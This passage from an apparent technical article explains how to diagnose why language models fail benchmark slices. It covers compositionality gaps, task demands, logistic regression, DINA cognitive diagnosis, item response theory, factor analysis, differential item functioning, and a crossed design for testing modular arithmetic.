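Much of these models' trouble was arithmetic, so their low scores without written reasoning do not show that they failed to understand word problems. On SVAMP, by contrast, where each problem takes a single operation, even the small models calculated well, often better than they chose the expression. The skill that holds a model back can therefore change from one benchmark to another, even when both are labelled "word problems".

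The set-up test requires writing one formula in letters, a skill that the original problem doesn't require. With written reasoning, Llama 3 8B produced the right formula for 56.7% of GSM8K problems. It must have solved at least 64.8% of the original problems that way, because written reasoning raised its score on them by 64.8 percentage points. It therefore solved at least 8% of the problems without producing the right general formula, though some of those answers may have come from memory, because GSM8K is public. Even the choice of letters matters a little. Replacing the usual $x$, $y$ and $z$ with random letters lowered the model's score without written reasoning from 45.7% to 41.0%.

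Cheng and colleagues also found signs of the two skills inside the model. On simple problems, Llama 3 8B seems to select the operation in its middle layers and calculate the result a few layers later. When they copied the activity of a middle layer from a problem with the answer $x - y$ into a problem that called for $5 + 3$, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. This suggests that the model itself separates set-up from computation, at least for problems with one or two operations.

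### Demands that come from the test

Sometimes the second skill comes from the way the evaluator asks the question. Developmental psychologists call this a *task demand*. A child may understand something and still fail a test of it because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

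One test measures whether a model can tell that "Rachelle had bought that chair" is grammatical and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is not. The direct method checks which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The other method shows the model both sentences, asks which is more grammatical, and expects the answer 1 or 2, so the model must also interpret a question and match a sentence to a number. Scores were generally lower with the second method, although both methods tested the same grammar.

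Hu and Frank measured the *demand gap* as a difference in log odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the model's accuracy with low and high demands. Accuracies of 90% and 60% give a gap of 1.8. The gap was smaller in larger models, both for grammar and for continuing patterns of digits, though the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046). A similar gap in word prediction also shrank with model size. A test with high demands can therefore exaggerate how much weaker a small model is than a large one in the skill being tested.

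Lowering the demands can also overstate a model's ability. Hu and Frank used trick questions such as one in which a chair and a coat cost 13 dollars together and the chair costs 10 dollars more than the coat. The intuitive answer for the coat is 3 dollars, and the correct answer is 1.50 dollars. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the intuitive one, but they gave much higher probability to unusual answers that were neither. Such a model passes a test that offers only the two options, even though it cannot solve the problem. This was also the only domain where the demand gap was not significantly related to model size.

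Newer models still fail for reasons of this kind. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) reports that a model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% after further training. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a training setting had removed the signal that teaches a model to end its answer. This made the model look worse at reasoning. Restoring the signal, with the same training data, raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4, higher than before the extra training. Every BBH item requires the model to stop at the right point, but no concept label mentions this skill.

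### When both parts succeed and the whole fails

Multiplying 95% by 70% assumes that a model with both skills can always use them together. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* with questions such as when a book's author was born. A model may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet fail to give the year when asked about the book. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right. Press and colleagues described this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022.

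On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. These models are old, but the results show that written reasoning can close much of the gap without always removing it.

Luck can create a gap of this kind. Suppose a model solves each of two parts on 80% of attempts, whatever the item, and always combines correct parts correctly. It will solve the whole 64% of the time. If the parts and the whole are each tested once, it will fail 36% of the items whose parts it got right. *Composition Collapse* (2026) guards against this in questions about dates and periods by also requiring the model to state each separate fact reliably. This requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed a single check of the parts and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points,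 so most of the failures remained.

Another approach is to compare the whole with the product of the parts, as *R-HORIZON* does for longer chains. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did this for pairs of GSM8K problems linked in the same way. In one pair, the model works out that there are six female unicorns in Scotland and then uses 6 as the volume of a locker. They defined the gap as

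$$\Delta = S_{\text{whole}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the solve rates on the separate problems. The lucky model above would have a gap of zero.

Most models scored below the product of their accuracies on the two separate problems, and the cheaper model in a family had a gap 2 to 12 times as large as the expensive one. Some models missed details in the first problem because a second one followed it. Others solved the first and then failed a second problem that they could solve alone. Models lost little accuracy on the second problem when the first was present but its answer wasn't needed, so having to use the earlier result was a large part of the difficulty.

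The gap also depends on which skills a question combines. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. In one question, the model must work out how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment, given a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers. Sixteen models got both steps right on 80% of the questions when the steps were tested separately, but solved only 51% of the full questions. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the gap was less than one percentage point.

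The full questions in *AgentCoMa* may be difficult for a reason besides combining the skills. The separate common-sense question asks which items go into the cabinet, which shows that the model has to choose among them, while the full question only asks how many. A model could correctly classify a hammer as non-electrical and still add up everything because it didn't identify the need to choose. Identifying that need is a third skill, which neither of the separate questions tests.

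### Four ways to isolate the second skill

We can look for a hidden skill by changing what the model has to do on an item it fails. We first have to guess what the skill is, usually by reading the failed solutions. Benchmark Profiling instead disables parts of a model to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on. For the rectangle item, there are four simple tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | What success suggests | What else the test changes |
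|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up only | Write the two equations | The geometry is sound | The answer has a new form, and the grader must accept equivalent equations |
| Intermediate result | Find the area, given the equations | The geometry was the obstacle | The solution is shorter, and the equations reveal the method |
| Calculator or equation solver | Solve the full item with the tool | The algebra was the obstacle | The model must use the tool correctly, and may use it for other steps |
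| Second skill alone | Find $xy$ from the equations, with no rectangle | The algebra is sound | The text is shorter, and the model no longer has to see that the item needs algebra |

Failure on these tests is harder to interpret. A model that can't write the equations may not understand the geometry, or may not be used to stopping before the answer. If a solver doesn't help, the model may have set up the wrong equations, or the right ones in a form the solver rejects. Each test therefore needs a trial on items the model already solves. If the model fails the set-up test on those too, the test is probably at fault.

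The effect of supplying an intermediate result is especially hard to interpret because the result does several things at once. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these effects separately. For each of 354 mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap, a list of intermediate goals with their answers. One model with 8 billion parameters then attempted each problem eight times with different kinds of help, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

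| Help | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Roadmap from a different problem | 78 |
| General advice to break the problem down | 96 |
| Correct roadmap, no answers | 123 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 119 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 140 |

The roadmap and its answers together helped the model solve 44 more problems, but the roadmap alone accounted for 27 of them. If Wang and colleagues had only tested the two together, they might have concluded that the model couldn't carry out the steps, when more than half of the gain came from knowing which steps to take. On 38 problems from AIME, another model solved 17 with the roadmap alone and 15 with the roadmap and answers. The right comparison for a hint that includes answers is therefore the same hint without them. A roadmap from another problem is a useful second control, because it shows whether any extra text would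 have helped.

Tools also change more than the calculation. Hosseini and colleagues had models solve their paired problems by writing Python programs, which generally improved scores, especially for small models. But the worked examples in the prompt included a line that passed the first answer into the second problem. Some of the improvement may have come from this reminder to use the first answer rather than from more reliable arithmetic.

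To test the second skill alone, it is best to use equations from the items the model failed, because easier ones would hide a weakness in algebra. Questions that isolate one skill are also shorter, which affects accuracy, but we can measure that effect. Alazraki and colleagues lengthened their common-sense questions to match the full ones by adding back the unused numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, though far less than on the full questions.

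Measuring both parts and the whole on the same items can show that three models with the same slice score have quite different weaknesses. These figures are invented.

| Model | Sets up the equations | Solves the equations | Expected on the whole | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 95% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 90% | 66.5% | −24 points |

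Model A is weak in algebra and model B in geometry. Model C has both skills but loses 24 points when an item requires them together. With 200 items, that loss has a margin of error of about ±8 points. With 20 items, the size of each set Fu and colleagues used, the margin would be about ±24, too large to distinguish model C from the others confidently.

### Is combining skills part of the concept?

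One could object that model C is weak in geometry, because knowing geometry includes knowing how to use it. A student who can write equations for a rectangle and solve equations on a worksheet, but can't find the rectangle's area, has not mastered the subject. On this view, the tests leave out part of the concept, so passing them doesn't show that the model has mastered geometry.

The difference in the last column is a *combination term*, which we can report next to the scores for the two parts. A developer should respond differently to a low algebra score than to a large combination term, and can do so without settling what "geometry" means.

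Measuring the combination term for several pairs of skills can also show whether the weakness is specific to one skill. If model C loses 24 points whenever a problem combines geometry with another skill, but loses none when a problem combines algebra and counting, we can reasonably say that it has trouble using geometry. If it loses as much on every pair, it has a general problem with combining skills.

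The loss may also be specific to one pair. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trained small models to perform operations on strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Each operation had its own learned prompt, a short block of numbers placed before the input. Most worked almost perfectly alone, but average accuracy was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply two in a single call, compared with at least 88% when each operation had a separate call. For one model, training one prompt next to another raised accuracy on that pair to 98%, but accuracy fell to 13% when the second prompt was replaced with a different one for the same operation. The experiment shows that a model can have two skills and still be unable to combine them, although learned prompts are an artificial case and the same models combined the new operations well with older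 ones they had seen in training.

Li and colleagues measured combination terms for the operations that mathematics problems require, such as counting, symbolic transformation and keeping track of constraints. Performance on some combinations was worse than the effects of their pairs would predict. Estimating many such terms takes a lot of data. Their 19 operations allow 171 pairs and 969 sets of three, so most combinations will occur in only a few items.

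A combination term also includes any failure that the tests of the parts don't measure. Wang and colleagues found that on 33–48% of problems, six models passed the test of every intermediate step but failed the full problem even with all the help available, a result they call the composition gap. When GPT-5.5 reviewed these failures, it attributed 22–29% of them to the grader, the answer format or a faulty reference answer. Excluding those reduced the gap to 24–37% of problems. Some of the roadmaps of intermediate steps also left out a necessary step.

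The test of the intermediate steps was lenient, too. A model passed a step if it solved it at least once in eight attempts, so a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass 83% of the time. Wang and colleagues never tested the last step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that lacks the skill needed for that step would therefore seem unable to combine the other skills.

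Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps of one problem in all eight attempts, but it failed the full problem in all eight, even with both intermediate answers in the prompt. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the full problem in six of eight attempts, so the problem was solvable from that point. It would take another test to tell whether Qwen3-8B failed to combine the two results or lacked a further skill.

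The objection is strongest for problems with no clear boundary between the skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trains models on separate skills, such as interpreting polygons and counting nested patterns, and then tests them on problems that need both, such as counting the nested structures within a polygon. It selects problems that a model can't solve by applying one skill after the other. In the rectangle item, the geometry step produces a pair of equations that the algebra step solves, so an evaluator can ask for the equations or supply them. If a problem has no such intermediate result, an evaluator can't test the steps separately, and working out how to combine the skills may be what the concept label is supposed to measure.

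## Statistical models and designed item sets that separate the causes

Trimming an input or supplying an intermediate result tests one suspected cause at a time, and someone has to rewrite the items. Regression can compare several causes at once from results that already exist, provided the items vary enough in length, wording and required skills. Each attempt is right or wrong, so the usual choice is logistic regression, which works with the log-odds of success. A solve rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. For item $i$, the equation is

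$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C_i + \beta_L L_i + \beta_W W_i + \beta_A A_i + u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving item $i$. $C_i$ is 1 if the item carries the concept label and 0 if it doesn't, and $L_i$ is the number of steps in the reference solution. $W_i$ is a feature of the wording, such as special notation, and $A_i$ is 1 if the item needs a particular auxiliary skill. A real analysis would have several wording and auxiliary-skill terms. Each $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of success that goes with a one-unit change in that property while the others stay the same, so $\beta_C$ is the difference in log-odds between items with and without the concept label at equal length, wording and auxiliary skills.

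In the invented benchmark where a model solved 58% of number theory items and 82% of the others, a regression on topic alone gives $\beta_C = -1.19$. Adding length to the regression brings this coefficient to zero, with a margin of error of ±0.84. With 200 items, we therefore can't rule out a topic effect of −0.84, which would lower the solve rate on a long item from 50% to 30%.

The last term, $u_i$, is the part of an item's difficulty that the measured properties don't explain. The regression treats these values as random draws from a bell curve centered on zero, so statisticians call them random effects. They matter when a model attempts each item several times. Suppose it makes 20 attempts at each of 20 items, and results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5. Those 400 attempts carry about as much information about the slice as 38 independent items. An analysis without $u_i$ would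 treat them as 400 independent items and report a margin of error about a third of the correct size.

*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with language models on the meaning of conditional sentences. Its statistical model included random effects for items and participants, with each language model counted as one participant, and removing either random effect made the fit significantly worse. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* used a random effect for each question to compare different answers to the same question. This approach works well for a property that varies within an item, such as its wording or the length of the model's answer. The concept label never varies within an item, so estimating $\beta_C$ accurately requires more items.

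A random effect doesn't remove confounding, because the regression assumes that $u_i$ is independent of the label. If number theory has more wrong answer keys than other topics, or if the model memorised more of the other items during training, $\beta_C$ includes the difference. If number theory makes solutions longer, $\beta_C$ measures only the direct effect and excludes any effect through solution length.

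The equation also gives solution length the same effect on the log-odds in every topic. We can relax this constraint with an interaction term, $\beta_{CL} C_i L_i$, but its interpretation depends on the scale. Lowering the log-odds by 1 reduces a solve rate of 95% to 87%, but a solve rate of 50% to 27%. The same coefficient can therefore mean a loss of 8 percentage points in one topic and 23 in another, so it helps to report solve rates next to the coefficients.

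### Rating what each item demands

Regression needs a value for each property of each item, and benchmarks rarely include these values. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 demands, each from 0 to 5. The rated collection is called ADeLe. The demands include logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. An item with ten easy additions is harder to get entirely right than an item with one, although it takes no more skill at adding. The ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters.

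To measure a model's ability on one demand, Zhou and colleagues drop every item rated higher on another demand, then fit a curve of success against the demand's level. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 items remained. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of them and had an ability of 4.3. If the collection contained 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, its solve rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

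The calculation has the advantage of using only one model's answers, but it keeps items on which two demands tie. For example, an item rated 4 for both natural science and logical reasoning stays in the science set, so a model that fails it through bad logic gets a lower estimate of its science ability.

### Q-matrices and the DINA model

Regression adds up the contributions of different skills, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, but many items require all of their skills at once. A language model that can't solve the equations for a rectangle won't find its area, however good its geometry is. Educational testing uses cognitive diagnosis models for this situation. They start from a Q-matrix, in which each row is an item, each column is a skill, and a 1 means that the item requires the skill.

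| Item | Modular arithmetic | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the remainder when $3^{20}$ is divided by 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Count the ways to choose two books from five | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Count the pairs of numbers from 1 to 20 whose sum is a multiple of 7 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest such model is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a test-taker either has a skill ($\alpha_k = 1$) or lacks it ($\alpha_k = 0$). For an item with Q-matrix entries $q_k$, define

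$$\eta = \prod_k \alpha_k^{\,q_k}$$

A skill that the item doesn't require contributes a factor of 1, so $\eta$ is 1 if the test-taker has every required skill and 0 if even one is missing. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-s)^{\eta}\, g^{\,1-\eta}$$

where $s$ is the chance of a slip by someone who has all the skills and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't. Let $s$ be 0.1 and $g$ be 0.2 for all three items. A model with both skills solves item 3 with probability 0.9. A model that knows modular arithmetic but can't count solves it with probability 0.2.

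We can use a model's answers to infer which skills it has, since we can't observe them directly. Suppose all four combinations of skills are equally likely before we see any answers, and the model then solves item 1 but fails items 2 and 3.

| Skills | Probability of these three results | Probability of this combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 18% |
| Modular arithmetic only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 79% |
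| Counting only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 2% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |

The model failed one of the two items that need modular arithmetic, so its score on that slice is 50%. But it most likely has that skill and lacks the other one.

DINA has no separate parameter for wording or length. Anything that makes a capable model fail, such as a confusing phrase, a long calculation or a wrong answer key, raises the item's slip rate.

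For some tests, experts can fill in the Q-matrix by hand, as in *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which diagnoses language models on financial knowledge. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, automated this for 903 of MATH's hardest items. They first clustered the items by their text into 28 skills, one skill per item, and then used the answers of 2,765 models to revise the matrix.

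The skill labelled "Congruence and Modular" ranked last. The fitted model gave language models an average probability of 31% of having it, compared with 50% for common divisors and multiples, a neighbouring topic. Trouble with modular arithmetic was therefore common among these older models, and a low score like Llama 3.3's may reflect the difficulty of the subject as much as a weakness particular to Llama.

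These figures are rough, however. Even models with every skill listed for an item failed it about half the time on average, so the 28 skills leave much of the difficulty unexplained. The averages also depend on which models are in the pool. Surprisingly, Llama 2 models averaged 28.5% on these items, while the newer Llama 3 models averaged 12.1%. Liu and colleagues had removed every model that solved fewer than 5% of the items, so perhaps only unusually strong versions of Llama 2 were left.

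The revisions to the Q-matrix were of mixed quality. One item asks for the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. It was classified under ranges of functions based on its text, and the revision based on the models' answers added equation solving, which the solution needs.

Another revision looks wrong. In this item, $x^2 + ax + b$ and $ax^2 + bx + 1$ have a root in common, with $a$ and $b$ real, and the task is to find every possible value of $a+b$. The revised matrix dropped complex numbers from the item's skills, which Liu and colleagues defend on the grounds that the solution needs no explicit calculation with them. But the answers are −1 and 2, and a model that considered only real roots would miss the 2, because it arises only when the shared root is complex.

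### Abilities as matters of degree

DINA's skills are all or nothing. Item response theory, also from educational testing, treats ability as a continuous quantity, and its multidimensional version gives each test-taker several abilities. With a list of abilities $\theta$, the chance of solving item $j$ is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j \cdot \theta + d_j)}}$$

The numbers in $a_j$, called loadings, measure how much each ability matters for the item, and $d_j$ measures how easy the item is. As in regression, a high value on one ability can make up for a low value on another. If an item has loadings of 1 on both algebra and geometry and $d_j = 0$, a model with abilities of 2 and −2 has the same 50% chance of answering correctly as a model with abilities of 0 and 0.

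In September 2026 the non-profit institute Ai2 applied this to 100 language models and more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety.

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and evaluators usually count it as a safety benchmark. But across the 100 models, BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning ability and −0.06 with the safety ability. In one item, a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who before any stereotype about age matters. A low BBQ score may therefore come from poor reasoning, just as a low geometry score may come from poor algebra.

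BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would solve an unseen item 79% of the time, compared with 70% when predicting from the model's average on the benchmark. But all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that other benchmarks could produce different abilities. Two broad abilities are also far too few to isolate weakness in a single concept, because modular arithmetic and counting would both fall under reasoning.

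Some analyses avoid the problem of overlapping skills by assuming that each item draws on only one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one ability per benchmark for 134 models, then looks for patterns among those abilities, and acknowledges that its method relies on this assumption. The assumption is false for geometry items that also need algebra.

Factor analysis estimates a few underlying abilities from a table of scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied it to the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found eight factors. They named each factor with the help of two language models, based on the benchmarks that load on it most. The seventh, "precision and fidelity", combines mathematics and the scoring of summaries.

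A factor analysis can fit the same scores in more than one way. If $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(\Lambda R)(\Lambda R)^{\top} = \Lambda R R^{\top} \Lambda^{\top} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}$$

so the rotated loadings predict exactly the same correlations between benchmarks. Suppose an algebra test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 on two factors and a geometry test has 0.4 and 0.8. We would call the factors algebra and geometry. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the loadings become 0.85 and 0.28 for algebra, and 0.85 and −0.28 for geometry. Now there seems to be one general ability, plus a smaller tendency to be better at one subject than the other. Both versions predict a covariance of 0.64 between the two tests, so the scores can't tell us which is right.

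Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that the loadings are determined only up to rotation, and they choose a rotation that makes the factors easier to interpret. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) specifies a structure in advance, with one general ability and additional domain-specific abilities. Both choices are reasonable, but neither is evidence that the model has those abilities inside it.

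### Items that are unexpectedly hard for one model

A slice may be hard for every model or only for the one we are diagnosing. Suppose a model solves 58 of 100 number theory items. If other models with the same overall ability solve about 60, the subject is hard and this model has no special weakness in it. If they solve about 80, this model solves about 22 fewer than expected, a gap more than five times the standard error.

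Test designers call this *differential item functioning*, and they normally use it to find exam questions that are harder for one group of people than for an equally able group. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, adapted it to five families of language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. For item $i$ and a model $m$ from family $f$, they write

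$$\ln\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f}$$

where $\eta_{im}$ is the part that the model's abilities predict, $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\delta_{i,f}$ is what remains for that family. (This $\eta$ is unrelated to the one in DINA.) A strongly negative $\delta_{i,f}$ means that the item is harder for the family than its abilities would suggest.

Zheng and Yang then rescored models on the half of each benchmark where the model families differed least. Among pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point, 31% to 47% reversed order on four of the five benchmarks. With random halves of the same composition, only 11% to 25% did. A lead this small can therefore depend on which items the benchmark includes.

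We can't identify the cause of a large $\delta$ from its size alone. Zheng and Yang warn that it may reflect a real ability the adjustment missed. If we match models on overall ability and one of them is bad at algebra, every geometry item that needs algebra will look unexpectedly hard for it. Long items would also look unexpectedly hard if the evaluator had cut that model's answers short.

The test can also compare two versions of the same items, such as translations, which change all the words but keep the mathematics or facts the same. For *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 models on primary-school word problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. Some languages are harder for the models overall, so they aligned the scales using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least as anchors. They checked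 whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English. The changes came from particular items rather than a shift across a whole language. When they ranked the 250 word problems by difficulty in each language, the standard deviation of an item's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places and ranged from under 3 to almost 92.

Translation therefore changes which items are hard, as well as making them a little harder overall, so a model could show different weaknesses on two translations of the same benchmark. Some of the items whose difficulty changed most may just be badly translated.

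### When no amount of data can separate two skills

As with the rectangle items that all need algebra, these methods can't separate two skills that always occur together. If every number theory item in a benchmark also requires counting, and no other item does, then $C_i = A_i$ throughout, and the regression contains

$$\beta_C C_i + \beta_A A_i = (\beta_C + \beta_A)\, C_i$$

The results determine only the sum. A total of −1.2 could come entirely from number theory, entirely from counting, or from any mixture of the two. Adding more items of the same kind, however many, would only make the estimate of the total more precise.

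If the two properties usually occur together, we can still separate their effects, but the estimates are less precise. In a linear regression, a correlation of $r$ between the properties multiplies the variance of each estimate by $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 1.6 when $r$ is 0.6 and about 10 when $r$ is 0.95.

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved that, with a correct Q-matrix, three conditions are necessary and sufficient for the data to determine all of DINA's slip rates, guess rates and shares of test-takers with each combination of skills. Every skill needs an item that requires it alone. Every skill must appear in at least three items. After we set aside one single-skill item per skill, no two columns of the remaining Q-matrix may be identical.

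Gu and Xu's numerical example has ten items and two skills. One item requires only the first skill, one requires only the second, and the other eight require both. This design meets the first two conditions but fails the third. They simulated 100,000 test-takers and found two solutions with exactly the same likelihood. In one, test-takers without the necessary skill guess each of the first two items correctly 20% of the time. In the other, they guess the first correctly 32% of the time and the second 5% of the time. There are infinitely many other solutions with the same likelihood.

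Sometimes the Q-matrix itself has to be estimated from the data. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that DINA then needs at least $K + \lceil \log_2 K \rceil + 1$ items for $K$ skills, which is 34 for the 28 skills in MATH. Benchmarks have plenty of items by that standard, but they may lack items of the right kinds. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the method recovered the Q-matrix almost perfectly, but half the items were designed to require a single skill.

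A wrong Q-matrix is more dangerous than an unhelpful one, because the answer it produces looks certain. Suppose 20 items carry only the label "modular arithmetic", but all of them also require counting. A model that knows modular arithmetic and can't count solves four of them by guessing. With the slip and guess rates from the earlier example, each failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks modular arithmetic by 8, and each success multiplies them by 2/9. Together that gives

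$$8^{16} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{9}\right)^{4} \approx 7 \times 10^{11}$$

DINA would give odds of about 700 billion to one in favor of the wrong diagnosis, and adding more items would raise them further. Other models' answers can reveal the mistake, but only if some of those models can count and others can't.

One model's answers to 903 items give 903 results, but DINA has 1,806 unknown slip and guess rates for those items, in addition to the model's unknown skills. Repeated attempts show how reliably the model solves each item, but not whether the item is hard for other models. The item parameters therefore have to come from other models, which are not an independent sample because many are modified copies of the same few originals. Zheng and Yang guarded against this by keeping at most five versions per family from each owner and by scoring models on items chosen with other owners' results.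 Zhou and colleagues add that the pool of models keeps changing, and that two factor analyses of language models a few months apart found different factors.

### A crossed experiment for modular arithmetic

To separate the suspected causes, we can write items in which they vary independently. Because we choose each item's properties, we don't need to estimate them from other models' answers.

Suppose we suspect that a model is weak at modular arithmetic, but its failures could also come from the wording, the solution length or weakness in an auxiliary skill, here solving simultaneous equations. Each item gives a starting number and a list of multipliers. In every round, the model multiplies the current number by the next multiplier, adds 4 and divides by 17. Each version of the item specifies what to keep from the division.

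| Property | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Keep the remainder | Keep the whole-number quotient |
| Wording | In words | In symbols, $n \bmod 17$ or $\lfloor n/17 \rfloor$ |
| Solution length | 3 rounds | 12 rounds |
| Auxiliary skill | Find the starting number by adding | Find the starting number from two equations |

With a starting number of 9 and a multiplier of 15, the first round gives 139, which is 8 × 17 + 3. The remainder version continues with 3 and the quotient version with 8. Both need the same division, so a model that is bad at dividing will do badly on both.

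Combining the four properties in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of item, or cells. A few design details let each property vary without changing the others. Every item prints all 12 multipliers, even if it uses only three, so that items with longer solutions don't also have longer inputs. The additions take as many steps as solving the equations would. Multipliers close to 17 help keep the quotients about as large as the remainders.

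The comparison is deliberately limited to whether remainders are harder for the model than quotients. A claim about modular inverses would need its own matched pair.

A program can produce items like these in any quantity. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides generators for 44 tasks, including systems of modular equations. Each can create more than $10^{15}$ different problems, so a model is very unlikely to have memorised one. Solvers check the answers, and the program excludes any problem whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit. The same precautions would suit this experiment.

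The *main effect* of a property is the average solve rate in the eight cells with one version of it, minus the average in the eight cells with the other. An *interaction* is a difference between differences. For concept and length, it is

$$(p_{\text{rem, long}} - p_{\text{rem, short}}) - (p_{\text{quo, long}} - p_{\text{quo, short}})$$

where each $p$ is an average over the four cells with that combination. If long solutions lower the solve rate by 30 points for remainders and 10 for quotients, the interaction is −20 points.

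### How many items it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two solve rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent items. For 50% against 60%, that comes to about 385 per group, or 770 altogether. Crossing the properties saves a great deal of work here, because the same 770 items, about 48 in each cell, serve for all four main effects. Four separate experiments would need 3,080. Interactions are harder to detect. Each of the four averages rests on a quarter of the items, and finding an interaction of 10 points takes about four times as many items as finding a main effect of that size.

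Pairing can reduce these numbers. One set of starting numbers and multipliers can produce all 16 versions, and the model attempts each in a separate conversation. Some sets of numbers lead to awkward calculations, but that affects both members of a pair. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) shows how this works for questions in several languages. If the log-odds of success are the model's ability in a language minus the item's difficulty, then subtracting one language from the other on the same item leaves

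$$(\theta_1 - b) - (\theta_2 - b) = \theta_1 - \theta_2$$

and the difficulty $b$ disappears. This requires the two versions to be equally difficult in themselves, so rewordings still need checking.

Pairing reduces the number of attempts needed more when the two results in a pair differ less often. Suppose the solve rate rises from 50% to 60% because 15% of items go from wrong to right and 5% go from right to wrong. Then about 155 pairs are enough, which is 310 attempts instead of 770. If results on the two versions were unrelated, half the pairs would differ and we would need about 390 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of attempts. To analyse the results, we need the regression from the start of this section, with a random effect for each set of numbers instead of each item.

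A pilot run should come first. If the model solves nearly everything, as a leading model of late 2026 probably would with three rounds, there will be too few failures to identify their causes. More rounds or larger numbers would lower the solve rates enough to make differences visible.

### Reading the results

The solve rates in this table are invented.

| Result | Remainders | Quotients | Likely reading |
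|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders are harder at both lengths | 70% short, 50% long | 90% short, 70% long | The model is weak at remainders, and length hurts it as well |
| Only length matters | 95% short, 60% long | 95% short, 60% long | Errors build up over the steps, whatever the topic |
| The gap is much larger for long solutions | 94% short, 78% long | 99% short, 94% long | The model makes slightly more errors per step with remainders |
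| The gap appears only in symbols | 80% words, 60% symbols | 80% words, 80% symbols | The model has trouble with the notation "mod" |
| Equations hurt both equally | 85% without, 60% with | 85% without, 60% with | The auxiliary skill is the weak point |
| The gap appears only with equations | 85% without, 55% with | 85% without, 75% with | The model has trouble using remainders together with algebra |
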